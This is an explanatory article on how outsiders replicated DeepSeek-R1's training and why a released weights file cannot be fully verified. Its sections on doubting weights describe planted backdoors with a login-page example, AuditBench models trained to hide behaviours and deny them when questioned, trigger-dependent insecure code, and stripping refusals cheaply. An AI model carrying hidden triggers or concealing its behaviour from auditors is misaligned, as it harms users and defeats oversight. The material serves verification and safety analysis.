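# Replicating a Training Recipe and Verifying the Weights a Lab Released

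## What an open-weight release contains and what it leaves out

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, but whose developer has withheld at least part of what went into making it. The download is mainly the *weights*, numbers that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls "the learned parameters determining how models process information." The report places releases on a range. At one end are fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights. Open-weight models are further along the range because they are released without the data or the training code, and often without both.

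The *recipe* consists of the data, the code, the settings and the order of steps that produced the weights. Other researchers often try to fill the gaps in a release by training a similar model. If this *replica* scores about as well on standard tests as the *original*, the file that the developer released, they report a successful replication. It is much less clear what the replica shows about the original, especially whether the original could have undisclosed behaviour.

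DeepSeek-R1 is a convenient model to follow from start to finish because DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made it, described many of the steps. The company released it on 20 January 2025 for mathematics, coding and other problems that take several steps of reasoning. By that September, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

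### From raw text to a released file

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. A developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with random weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens the predictions are good, and the developer has a *base model*. DeepSeek's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, cost roughly $6 million. *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in the OSAI Index's catalogue of how open AI models are, lists the company's figure for the training text as 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English.

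A base model continues text and does little else reliably. If you give it a question, it may reply with five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is the set of later stages that teach it to answer, reason or refuse.

One way to do this is by example, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. The trainers assemble a dataset D of pairs, each a question q with a good written-out answer c, and adjust the weights θ to make the following quantity as small as they can. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, give it in a slightly more formal notation:

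L(θ) = − average of log p(c | q; θ) over all pairs (q, c) in D

Here p(c | q; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to answer c after question q. Pretraining minimises much the same quantity, with running text in place of questions and answers. Training takes the dataset D and a starting θ and produces a new θ. An open-weight release provides the final θ, but the weights file does not list what D contained.

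The other way is by reward, or reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used in a new way by applying it to DeepSeek-V3-Base with no worked examples. The model made several attempts at each problem, and simple rules scored them on whether the final answer matched the known one, whether the code ran, and whether the reasoning sat between the right markers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group and makes the better ones more probable. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and switched between languages.

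So for R1 itself the company used a longer sequence, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, added material on writing and other everyday tasks, and fine-tuned on the mixture. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, puts that mixture at about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness, with some of the reward coming from another neural network that estimates what people would prefer. All this cost $294,000, a small fraction of what the base model cost.

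DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on R1's outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. The technique is ordinary but becomes contentious when the owner of the model that produced the outputs has forbidden it.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as a "fully open-source model" and put "code and models" under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Calling R1 fully open-source is wrong by the Commission's definition. The December 2025 version of the OSAI Index lists the training code as missing, noting that the R1 repository "does not contain code", and lists both sets of training data as undocumented apart from their size.

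| Part | Public? | What outsiders have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base | Yes | The file |
| Weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models | Yes | The files |
| Account of the method | Yes | A technical report (January 2025) and a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* (September 2025) |
| Pretraining data | No | A token count and two languages |
| Post-training data | No | Approximate sizes and general kinds |
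| Training code | No | Nothing |
| Post-training settings | In part | Little at first, more in the later version of the paper |

The row on settings describes the situation in May 2025, when Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field and found that DeepSeek had released neither the data nor the configurations for its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They reported that about 600,000 of the 800,000 fine-tuning samples were for reasoning and about 200,000 were not, but warned that their account of how DeepSeek generated the samples relied on limited details. In response to referees for *Nature*, DeepSeek later clarified technical points, including the kinds of data it had used, but kept the data itself private. Because of these gaps, many groups, including Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, set out to rebuild the model with their own datasets.

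Someone who downloads R1 has a file of weights and DeepSeek's account of how it made them. They can easily check some of the account against the file, such as the number and arrangement of the weights. But they mostly have to trust DeepSeek about the data and the training steps, which determine how the model behaves.

### Why some users doubt such files

Nobody can read a weights file the way a programmer reads source code. R1's contains hundreds of billions of numbers, each of which means little by itself. This leaves room for a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. For example, someone with access to the fine-tuning data could add examples that answer requests mentioning a certain company with a subtly flawed login page. The finished model would write sound code for everybody else, so a tester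 who never typed the company's name would see nothing wrong.

A developer can readily plant undeclared behaviour in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models built for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained not to confess it under direct questioning. Hidden behaviour of this kind need not have a trigger, so the category is wider than backdoors. Such experiments are not evidence that DeepSeek or any other developer has done this.

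In the United States the doubt has centred on Chinese developers. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an inquiry into American companies' use of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others. Their reasons, given in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), include censorship in the models' answers, unauthorised distillation from American systems and uncertainty about where the models come from. The chairmen told Airbnb that firms adopting such models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". Airbnb runs a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

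The two committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026. Its fifth finding, as published by the House Homeland Security Committee, is that the risks from Chinese models are growing along with the models' abilities, and that their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The finding is about risk, and neither it nor the chairmen's foreword contains an allegation that any developer planted a backdoor.

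The evidence that Bot Mutiny lists under the finding also doesn't include a planted backdoor. It includes an assessment that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks unaided, and an estimate that someone could cut that model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for $4,400. Both are serious, but the first is an ability that can be measured openly, and the second is something a user can do to a file after downloading it. However, Bot Mutiny's account draws on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages. The full discussion of the finding begins on page 29 and a classified annex follows, so we can't conclude that the committees know of no backdoor. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an earlier report by the House Select Committee on China about DeepSeek alone, lists findings on data flowing to China, propaganda, distillation and export-controlled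 chips. The data flows through the back-end infrastructure of DeepSeek's online service, so a company that runs the weights on its own machines avoids that problem.

The remaining item in Bot Mutiny's list comes closest to a backdoor. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt referred to politically sensitive topics. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the stated customer was a US defence contractor. The test was run by Hirundo, a company that sells a remedy for such problems, so an independent replication would be useful. Even if the result is correct, it does not show intent, because a model can learn an odd association between a customer's name and sloppy code from its training text without anybody having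 wanted it to. An accident of this kind and a planted backdoor could look the same from the outside, since in both cases a certain input leads to worse code. They differ in the file's *provenance*, the true history of the data and computations that produced it and of who has held it.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about open-weight models tend to conflate three questions: whether the published recipe works, whether these particular weights came from it, and whether the file is safe to run. For example, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an investigation focused on the models' origin, data, training and possible distillation, which all bear on where the weights came from, but its fifth finding is about how the models behave.

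In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, said in a *Nature* news article reprinted by Scientific American that other labs' replication attempts suggested the recipe was probably good enough without such help, though he could not be 100% sure R1 had done without it. The replications are evidence that the method can produce a strong reasoning model, but DeepSeek could still have used something extra to train its own. It could as easily have added a few thousand examples containing a trigger, and the replicas would have come out the same.

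People can learn which base model a product was built on without learning how that base model was trained or whether it has flaws. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, sold a flagship model called Composer 2 as its own. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, the public learned that Composer 2 was built on a base model from Moonshot AI only after an independent developer identified it. The discovery did not show whether another lab could follow Moonshot's methods and get a comparable model. If Moonshot's weights had a hidden flaw, Composer 2 may well have inherited it. Even a complete training history does not guarantee that a model is safe. Sheshadri and colleagues know exactly how they made their 56 models, and all of them are flawed.

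Finally, testers can partly measure a model's safety without knowing its training recipe. On 30 September 2025 CAISI, a US government centre, published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to pull it away from the user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That may be all a company needs to know when deciding whether to let such a model read incoming email. The result does not show which training data caused the weakness, whether anyone intended it, or whether DeepSeek's paper describes the training accurately. A good result would have covered only the kinds of attack the testers tried, and any trigger they had not thought of would have remained in the weights.

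## How outsiders rebuilt DeepSeek-R1

People who say they have replicated a model can mean at least three things. In a *rerun*, outsiders repeat the training with the developer's own code, data and settings. In a *reimplementation*, they follow the published method but substitute data they can get, and usually write much of the code themselves. In an *imitation*, they collect the original's answers and train another model to produce similar ones, which is distillation with the original as the teacher.

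Outsiders can compare the weights from a rerun with the released weights one by one. A reimplementation will have different weights, so they can only compare how the two models behave. An imitation doesn't have to follow the original's recipe, because it learns from a teacher model that already has the abilities the recipe produced.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can rerun R1's training, because the company published neither the training code nor the data. Every outside project is therefore a reimplementation, an imitation or a mixture of the two, depending on which model it is compared with. For example, a team that trains a small model on new outputs from R1 has reimplemented the method behind DeepSeek's six distilled models, but it has only imitated R1 itself.

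### The "substantially equivalent" standard

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer has to disclose where all the data came from, how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any that is public or for sale. R1 meets the requirement for weights but not those for code and data.

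The definition lets a developer keep some data private if there is a reason nobody can share it. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, gives medical records as an example. The developer must describe the records in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The hospital could then train a substantially equivalent system on different people's records. That would be a reimplementation, so a release can satisfy the definition without making a rerun possible.

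Getting an identical model is much harder. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what determines a trained model: the code, data and settings, but also the software libraries, the hardware and the random numbers drawn during training. Those numbers depend partly on how the system scheduled work across many machines. The top tier of the Linux Foundation's openness framework calls for the raw data, intermediate weights and logs, but Hatta argues that even meeting that standard does not ensure that someone who rebuilds the model will get the same bits.

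The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, has objected that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not ensure reproducibility, because a substantially equivalent dataset is not the original. The Initiative answers that even developers struggle to repeat their own training reliably, and that requiring complete data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

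Which side is right depends on what the user wants the release for. An equivalent model is enough for someone who wants to improve the model or build a competitor, but not for someone who suspects a backdoor, because the equivalent model may lack it. The definition includes no test of equivalence, so it doesn't rule this out. If a rerun produced bit-for-bit identical weights, the suspicious user would at least know that any hidden behaviour came from the published code and data, and could search there.

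### Training on R1's own answers

Many of the projects that followed R1's release trained a smaller model on examples R1 had written. Each example contained a question, a *reasoning trace* (the working R1 writes out before answering) and a final answer. Fine-tuning raised the probability that the smaller model assigned to each token of R1's text.

R1's traces are long. Hugging Face's early progress report *Open-R1* put the average in one dataset at about 6,000 tokens, with some traces above 20,000. A single solved problem therefore gives the student thousands of small corrections towards R1's phrasing. Teams usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer, which they detect by comparing the result with a known solution or by running the code. This filter checks only the final answer, so the reasoning in the remaining traces stays exactly as R1 wrote it.

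Hugging Face started its Open-R1 project about a week after DeepSeek released the model. The project's repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), sets out a plan in three steps:

1. Replicate DeepSeek's distilled models by distilling a high-quality dataset from R1.
2. Replicate the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which would probably require large new sets of problems in mathematics, reasoning and code.
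3. Show that outsiders can take a base model through several stages of training to a finished reasoning model.

On 26 May 2025 Hugging Face announced that it had completed step 1. It released 350,000 verified traces generated by R1 in mathematics, coding and science, and used them to train OpenR1-Distill-7B. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights. DeepSeek had used the same starting model for its own distilled model of that size, and the two distilled models had similar benchmark scores.

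That announcement is the last entry in the project's news. A year later, in May 2026, the repository still had no report that step 2 or 3 was complete. It does contain tools for step 2, including a script for DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, a reward function that runs a model's code against test cases, and demonstration settings for models of about 1.5 billion weights. So far the project has reproduced one of the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, although Hugging Face describes the project as "a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1".

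Outsiders could attempt to rerun the training of OpenR1-Distill-7B, which they can't do for R1. Hugging Face's page for the model lists the dataset, learning rate, number of passes through the data, software versions and random seed (42), and links to the training logs. Another team could repeat the fine-tuning from the same Qwen weights and compare the result with the weights Hugging Face released. This would test only Hugging Face's account of its own model, not DeepSeek's account of R1.

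In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) also set out to replace DeepSeek's private data with public material. They collected about a million mathematics problems, had a small model attempt each one, and kept the roughly 76,000 that it often failed. They then trained their own model in three stages, all of which used text generated by R1. The first stage used R1's correct solutions to the 76,000 problems, and the second used about 3,000 harder problems that R1 itself sometimes got wrong. In the third, they paired correct answers from R1 with wrong ones from their own model and trained the model to prefer R1's.

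The long reasoning "from scratch" in the paper's title starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba had already pretrained and taught to follow instructions. Other versions of Light-R1 start from DeepSeek's own distilled models, which were even further along in training. Wen and colleagues trained these on their 3,000 hardest examples, so the results also reflect whatever the models had learned from DeepSeek's private data.

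The OpenThoughts project began close to R1 and moved away from it. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 114,000 questions with R1's answers, then one of about a million examples, some 600,000 of which came from Open-R1's mathematics data. To design the next version, the team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each, they changed one step in preparing the data, produced 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on them. Surprisingly, filtering out bad answers gave no significant improvement, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 even though it scored lower on the target benchmarks.

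So the project used QwQ-32B as the teacher to write the final 1.2 million training examples. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. This is good evidence that distillation works with public data, but weak evidence about DeepSeek's recipe, because by then the project had replaced both the data and the teacher.

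Two datasets in the survey by Zhang and colleagues are tiny by comparison. The s1K-1.1 dataset has 1,000 examples, which its makers selected from 59,000 questions and paired with R1's traces. LIMO has 817 examples, with solutions from human experts, R1, one of R1's distilled versions and a Qwen model. Its makers were not mainly trying to reproduce R1. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on either dataset produced a model strong at competition mathematics, though DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples. A plausible explanation is that Qwen already had most of the ability and needed only a few good demonstrations to use it. If so, these projects show little about how R1 acquired its ability.

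### Training on right and wrong answers

Other teams tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning used to train R1-Zero. They needed only problems whose answers a program can check, and no text from R1.

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong give enough detail to follow the arithmetic. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earns a reward r of +1 if its final answer matches the known one and −1 if it doesn't. GRPO then converts each reward into an *advantage*:

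A = (r − mean of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. A rare success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than a routine success on an easy one. If all 16 attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

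In this reinforcement learning setup, the reward depends only on the final answer, so any reasoning habits must come from the starting model and its own trial and error. Fine-tuning on R1's traces instead trains a model to reproduce R1's wording token by token.

The ByteDance team applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reported its own run of the R1-Zero method on the same base model, which allowed an unusually direct comparison. DeepSeek's version scored 47 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the ByteDance team's first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30. The team noted that other groups had run into similar trouble and suggested that the R1 paper might have left out critical details.

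It then closed the gap by changing the method one piece at a time:

| Change | AIME 2024 score |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore attempts that ran into the length limit, instead of punishing them | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Add a penalty that grows as an attempt nears the length limit | 41 |
| Weight every token equally, instead of every attempt | 42 |
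| Replace problems on which all or none of the attempts were right | 50 |

To let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, the team raised a safety limit in GRPO from 1.2 to 1.28. The algorithm stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has grown by this factor since the attempts were written. At 1.2, the limit has no effect on a token with a probability of 0.9, since 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but a token at 0.01 can only reach about 0.012. Unusual continuations therefore gain probability very slowly, and the model's attempts at a problem eventually become nearly identical, which leaves it little to learn from.

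A well-equipped team therefore could not match DeepSeek's result using only the description DeepSeek had published by March 2025, but could with several additions. The final score doesn't show whether DeepSeek had used the same additions, different ones, or something else, such as better problems.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, started from the same Qwen model and also beat DeepSeek's run on it, on the AIME and two other benchmarks. They did it in a tenth of the training steps and with a different algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that an attempt will end up earning. With the settings that Hu and colleagues chose, the terms in its formula cancel until the advantage of a token is simply

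A = R − V

where R is the attempt's final reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise) and V is the critic's prediction from the question and the text so far. So a token gets credit when the attempt turns out better than the critic expected at that point. Hu and colleagues also dropped DeepSeek's reward for the right format, and found that the base model picked up the format quickly anyway.

Hu and colleagues trained on about 129,000 problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 72,000 of these came mainly from an Open-R1 dataset that includes R1's solutions to each problem. Hu and colleagues needed only the questions and reference answers, so they did not train on R1's reasoning.

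Both teams succeeded with Qwen2.5, which makes it hard to tell how much the reward contributed. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, point out that Qwen2.5's base models check and correct their own work before any reinforcement learning. They ran GRPO on ten base models, including some from the Llama and Mistral families, with about 8,000 mathematics problems per run, and accuracy rose in all ten. In Mistral-Small-24B, behaviours such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end appeared in almost none of the responses before training and in about half afterwards. In the 7- and 32-billion-weight Qwen models, these behaviours were common from the start and their frequency hardly changed.

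The Mistral result is better evidence than any Qwen result that the reward can produce self-checking, but the effect depends on the model. The older Mistral-7B produced incoherent text in mixed languages, and its reasoning did not noticeably improve. The largest Qwen model in the study scored 27 on the 2024 AIME, close to the ByteDance team's first result with plain GRPO. This study trained on much easier problems, so the similar scores may be a coincidence.

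*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several of the many smaller efforts. In one, TinyZero, the makers trained a model of 3 billion weights for less than $30 and saw it begin to correct itself on arithmetic and logic puzzles.

### What the replicas were built from

The table sets out the main projects. The entries for s1K-1.1 and LIMO follow Zhang and colleagues.

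| Project | Starting model | Source of the training data | Size | DeepSeek stage reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-R1, step 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Traces written by R1 | 350,000 traces | Distilled models |
| Light-R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Public problems, solutions written by R1 | 76,000, then about 3,000 | Distilled models |
| OpenThoughts, 114K version | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32B-Instruct | Traces written by R1 | 114,000 questions | Distilled models |
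| OpenThoughts3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Traces written by QwQ-32B | 1.2 million examples | Distillation, with another teacher |
| s1K-1.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Traces written by R1 | 1,000 examples | Distilled models |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Solutions from experts and several models, including R1 | 817 examples | None directly |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B base | Public and synthetic problems with answers | 129,000 problems | R1-Zero |
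| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B base | Problems from the web and competition sites | 17,000 problems | R1-Zero |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten base models | Two public sets of mathematics problems | About 8,000 per run | R1-Zero |

The survey covers more projects than these, and 12 of the 23 outside entries it lists learned from text that R1 had written. Eight of the 23 trained on examples, and all eight used R1's reasoning, though LIMO mixed it with other material. The other 15 are models that teams trained by reinforcement learning. Four of those started from DeepSeek's distilled models or a descendant of one, so R1's text had already shaped their weights.

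These 12 can't count as independent confirmation of DeepSeek's recipe because they relied on R1's answers, and they may have picked up some of its other traits along with its reasoning. The remaining 11 didn't use R1's answers, so they are better evidence that the method works, but they have no connection to R1's weights either. Almost all of the 23 derive from a Qwen model, and none started from R1's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, even though anyone can download it.

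Outsiders have rebuilt some stages of R1's training much more often than others. The reinforcement learning projects in the survey's list reward only correct answers, the right format or a suitable length, so none of them covers DeepSeek's last round of training, for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only one of the eight example-based projects, a dataset called AM, included general material like the writing tasks in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data. The replicas therefore mostly test how R1 learned to do mathematics and write code, and hardly test how DeepSeek taught it what to refuse and how to answer other kinds of questions.

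## Why most replications skip pretraining

Every reconstruction of R1 described so far started from a model that someone else had pretrained. Pretraining costs far more than the later stages, and DeepSeek withheld most of the information a team would need to repeat it. Repeating it would also mostly reproduce a model that is already available to download.

### What the two stages cost

DeepSeek measures its training in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumes that renting an Nvidia H800 costs $2 an hour. The table combines the company's figures from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

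| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3's own post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 GPU-hours, or the $294,000 that news reports gave as the cost of R1. The ratio between the two stages is therefore

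2,664,000 / 147,000 ≈ 18

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about 198 hours and R1 in about 80, using 512 chips for each. It pretrained V3 on 2,048 chips in just under two months. That pretraining would have taken about seven months on 512 chips.

Neither total covers the full cost of developing its model. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 figure excludes V3-Base itself and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model with older A100 chips. Both figures are rental estimates, so they also leave out salaries.

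The excluded experiments can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this finding from an analysis that includes the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A replicator could avoid some of this spending by copying choices that DeepSeek had already tested, but would still need trial runs to check its own data and code. Large runs can also go wrong. DeepSeek had no serious trouble training V3, but prediction error jumped repeatedly during training of its later V4 models, and going back to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the jumps from recurring.

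Typical R1 replications cost very little by comparison. TinyZero cost less than $30. For Hugging Face's OpenR1-Distill-7B, a rough estimate is possible from a common approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × N × T

Training takes about 6NT operations, where N is the number of weights that take part in processing each token and T is the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Hugging Face trained a model with 7 billion weights on 350,000 traces. If these averaged 6,000 tokens, as in the earlier Open-R1 dataset, one pass covers about 2.1 billion tokens and takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Epoch AI assumes an H800 achieves 15 to 35 percent of its peak speed in this kind of training. One pass would then take 70 to 165 GPU-hours and cost $140 to $330.

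Even ten passes would cost at most about $3,300. This excludes the cost of having R1 write the traces, which is also modest, judging by the $10,000 DeepSeek spent creating its own fine-tuning data. V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used for each token, so the same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for its pretraining, about 37,000 times as many as one pass of Hugging Face's fine-tuning.

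### Post-training's growing share

DeepSeek's post-training has grown quickly relative to pretraining. It used 0.2 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining for V3 and 5.5 percent as many for R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost for a model released in December 2025. DeepSeek argued in that paper that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training.

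Other developers have also used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. MiniMax used about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours on this stage alone for its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. That is 512 chips for three weeks, and about 1.8 times DeepSeek's total for R1. Cursor has disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

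The pattern is not universal. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours for pretraining a much smaller model and only about 4,000 for post-training. GPU-hours can mislead, though, because a chip does less arithmetic per hour in post-training, where the model spends much of the time generating text. The chips reached 21 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but stayed well below 10 percent in post-training.

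It is unclear how far the shift should go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted curves to experiments that included models of only 20 million weights, and concluded that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), however, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

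Pretraining has become more expensive in absolute terms as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights to process each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula above, this took about three times as much arithmetic as pretraining V3. At V3's efficiency and rental price, it would take nearly 8 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million.

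If post-training keeps growing, outsiders may have to skip parts of it too. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model with reinforcement learning inside 51 million small virtual machines. Few replication projects could run anything on that scale.

### What a replicator doesn't know

DeepSeek described the settings for V3's pretraining closely but the data hardly at all, so more money would not be enough to repeat it. A competent team could copy the settings. For example, the V3 report gives the whole schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The rate rose to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens, and fell to a tenth of its peak over the next 4.3 trillion. The report also gives the number of layers and the batch sizes,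 including how the batch sizes changed during training.

DeepSeek wrote that its pretraining corpus had 14.8 trillion "high-quality and diverse tokens" and added in the *Nature* supplement that they came only from plain web pages and e-books. It has not published a list of the pages or books. A replicator could start from a public web crawl, but one made today would contain different pages, and different machine-written text, from the one DeepSeek used.

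The replicator would then have to guess how DeepSeek filtered the pages. The V3 report mentions a pipeline refined to reduce redundancy while keeping the text diverse, but gives no rules or thresholds. Two teams could start with the same crawl, remove duplicates and low-quality pages in different ways, and train on quite different text.

The report also has no percentages for the data mixture, although DeepSeek increased the proportion of mathematics and programming compared with its previous model, V2, and added languages other than English and Chinese. The proportions matter for R1 in particular because, DeepSeek thinks, the mathematics and code exposed V3-Base to a lot of written-out reasoning. This let the model produce plausible attempts at a problem, which reinforcement learning could then select from and improve. A replica trained on much less of this material might respond poorly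 to R1's post-training, even if DeepSeek had described it perfectly.

Finally, the replicator doesn't know the order of the training data. Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining, when small updates bring the weights to their final values. DeepSeek published the learning rates for V3's last 500 billion tokens, but not which documents those tokens came from.

DeepSeek is typical in this. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or model groups against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 met the criterion for the size of the data, but none met the criteria for the mix of subject areas, data that others could replicate, or access to the training code. The 14 open-source entries, which include OLMo, Marin and Apertus, all met the criteria for replicable data and access to the training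 code.

The scores have also fallen over time. DeepSeek's first three models each met 6 of the 24 criteria, V3-Base met 5, V3.2 met 4 and V4-Flash met 3. Islam and Zaman credited older documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, so a lower score can mean that DeepSeek left out a description, not that it became more secretive. Either way, a replicator lacks the information. The V4 report describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories".

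### Little reward for a second run

A small team has a good chance of finding something new in post-training research. The team can download a base model, change one part of the method, and measure the effect against published scores. ByteDance's changes to GRPO were useful to other researchers whether or not DeepSeek had used them. The team can also afford to repeat an experiment that fails.

Suppose instead that a team spent $5 million rebuilding V3-Base. If it succeeded, it would have a base model about as good as one anybody can download. If the replica scored lower, nobody could tell whether DeepSeek's account was wrong or the team had chosen worse data, so the team would have trouble turning the result into an interesting paper.

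The replica would also be out of date. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks, even though it uses 13 billion weights per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion. By the formula above, pretraining V4-Flash on its 32 trillion tokens took about a quarter less arithmetic than pretraining V3. A team with enough money to pretrain V3 in 2026 could reasonably expect to build a better model.

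Teams with that kind of budget tend to build something new. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights that the American company Arcee AI and its partners pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. They took several ideas from DeepSeek, including the layout of its network and part of its method for splitting text into tokens. But they chose their own data, built their own token vocabulary, and changed a balancing method after their first runs became unstable. Similarly, *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a new family of open-source models with up to 379 billion weights.

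Some organisations have a security reason to pay for pretraining. Sirovatka and colleagues write that businesses often need to know where a model's data came from and want to avoid "opaque third-party checkpoints", meaning weights from someone else's undocumented training. But a new model with a known history would meet that need at least as well as a rebuilt V3-Base, and it would replace DeepSeek's weights without testing them.

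### Teams that did repeat pretraining

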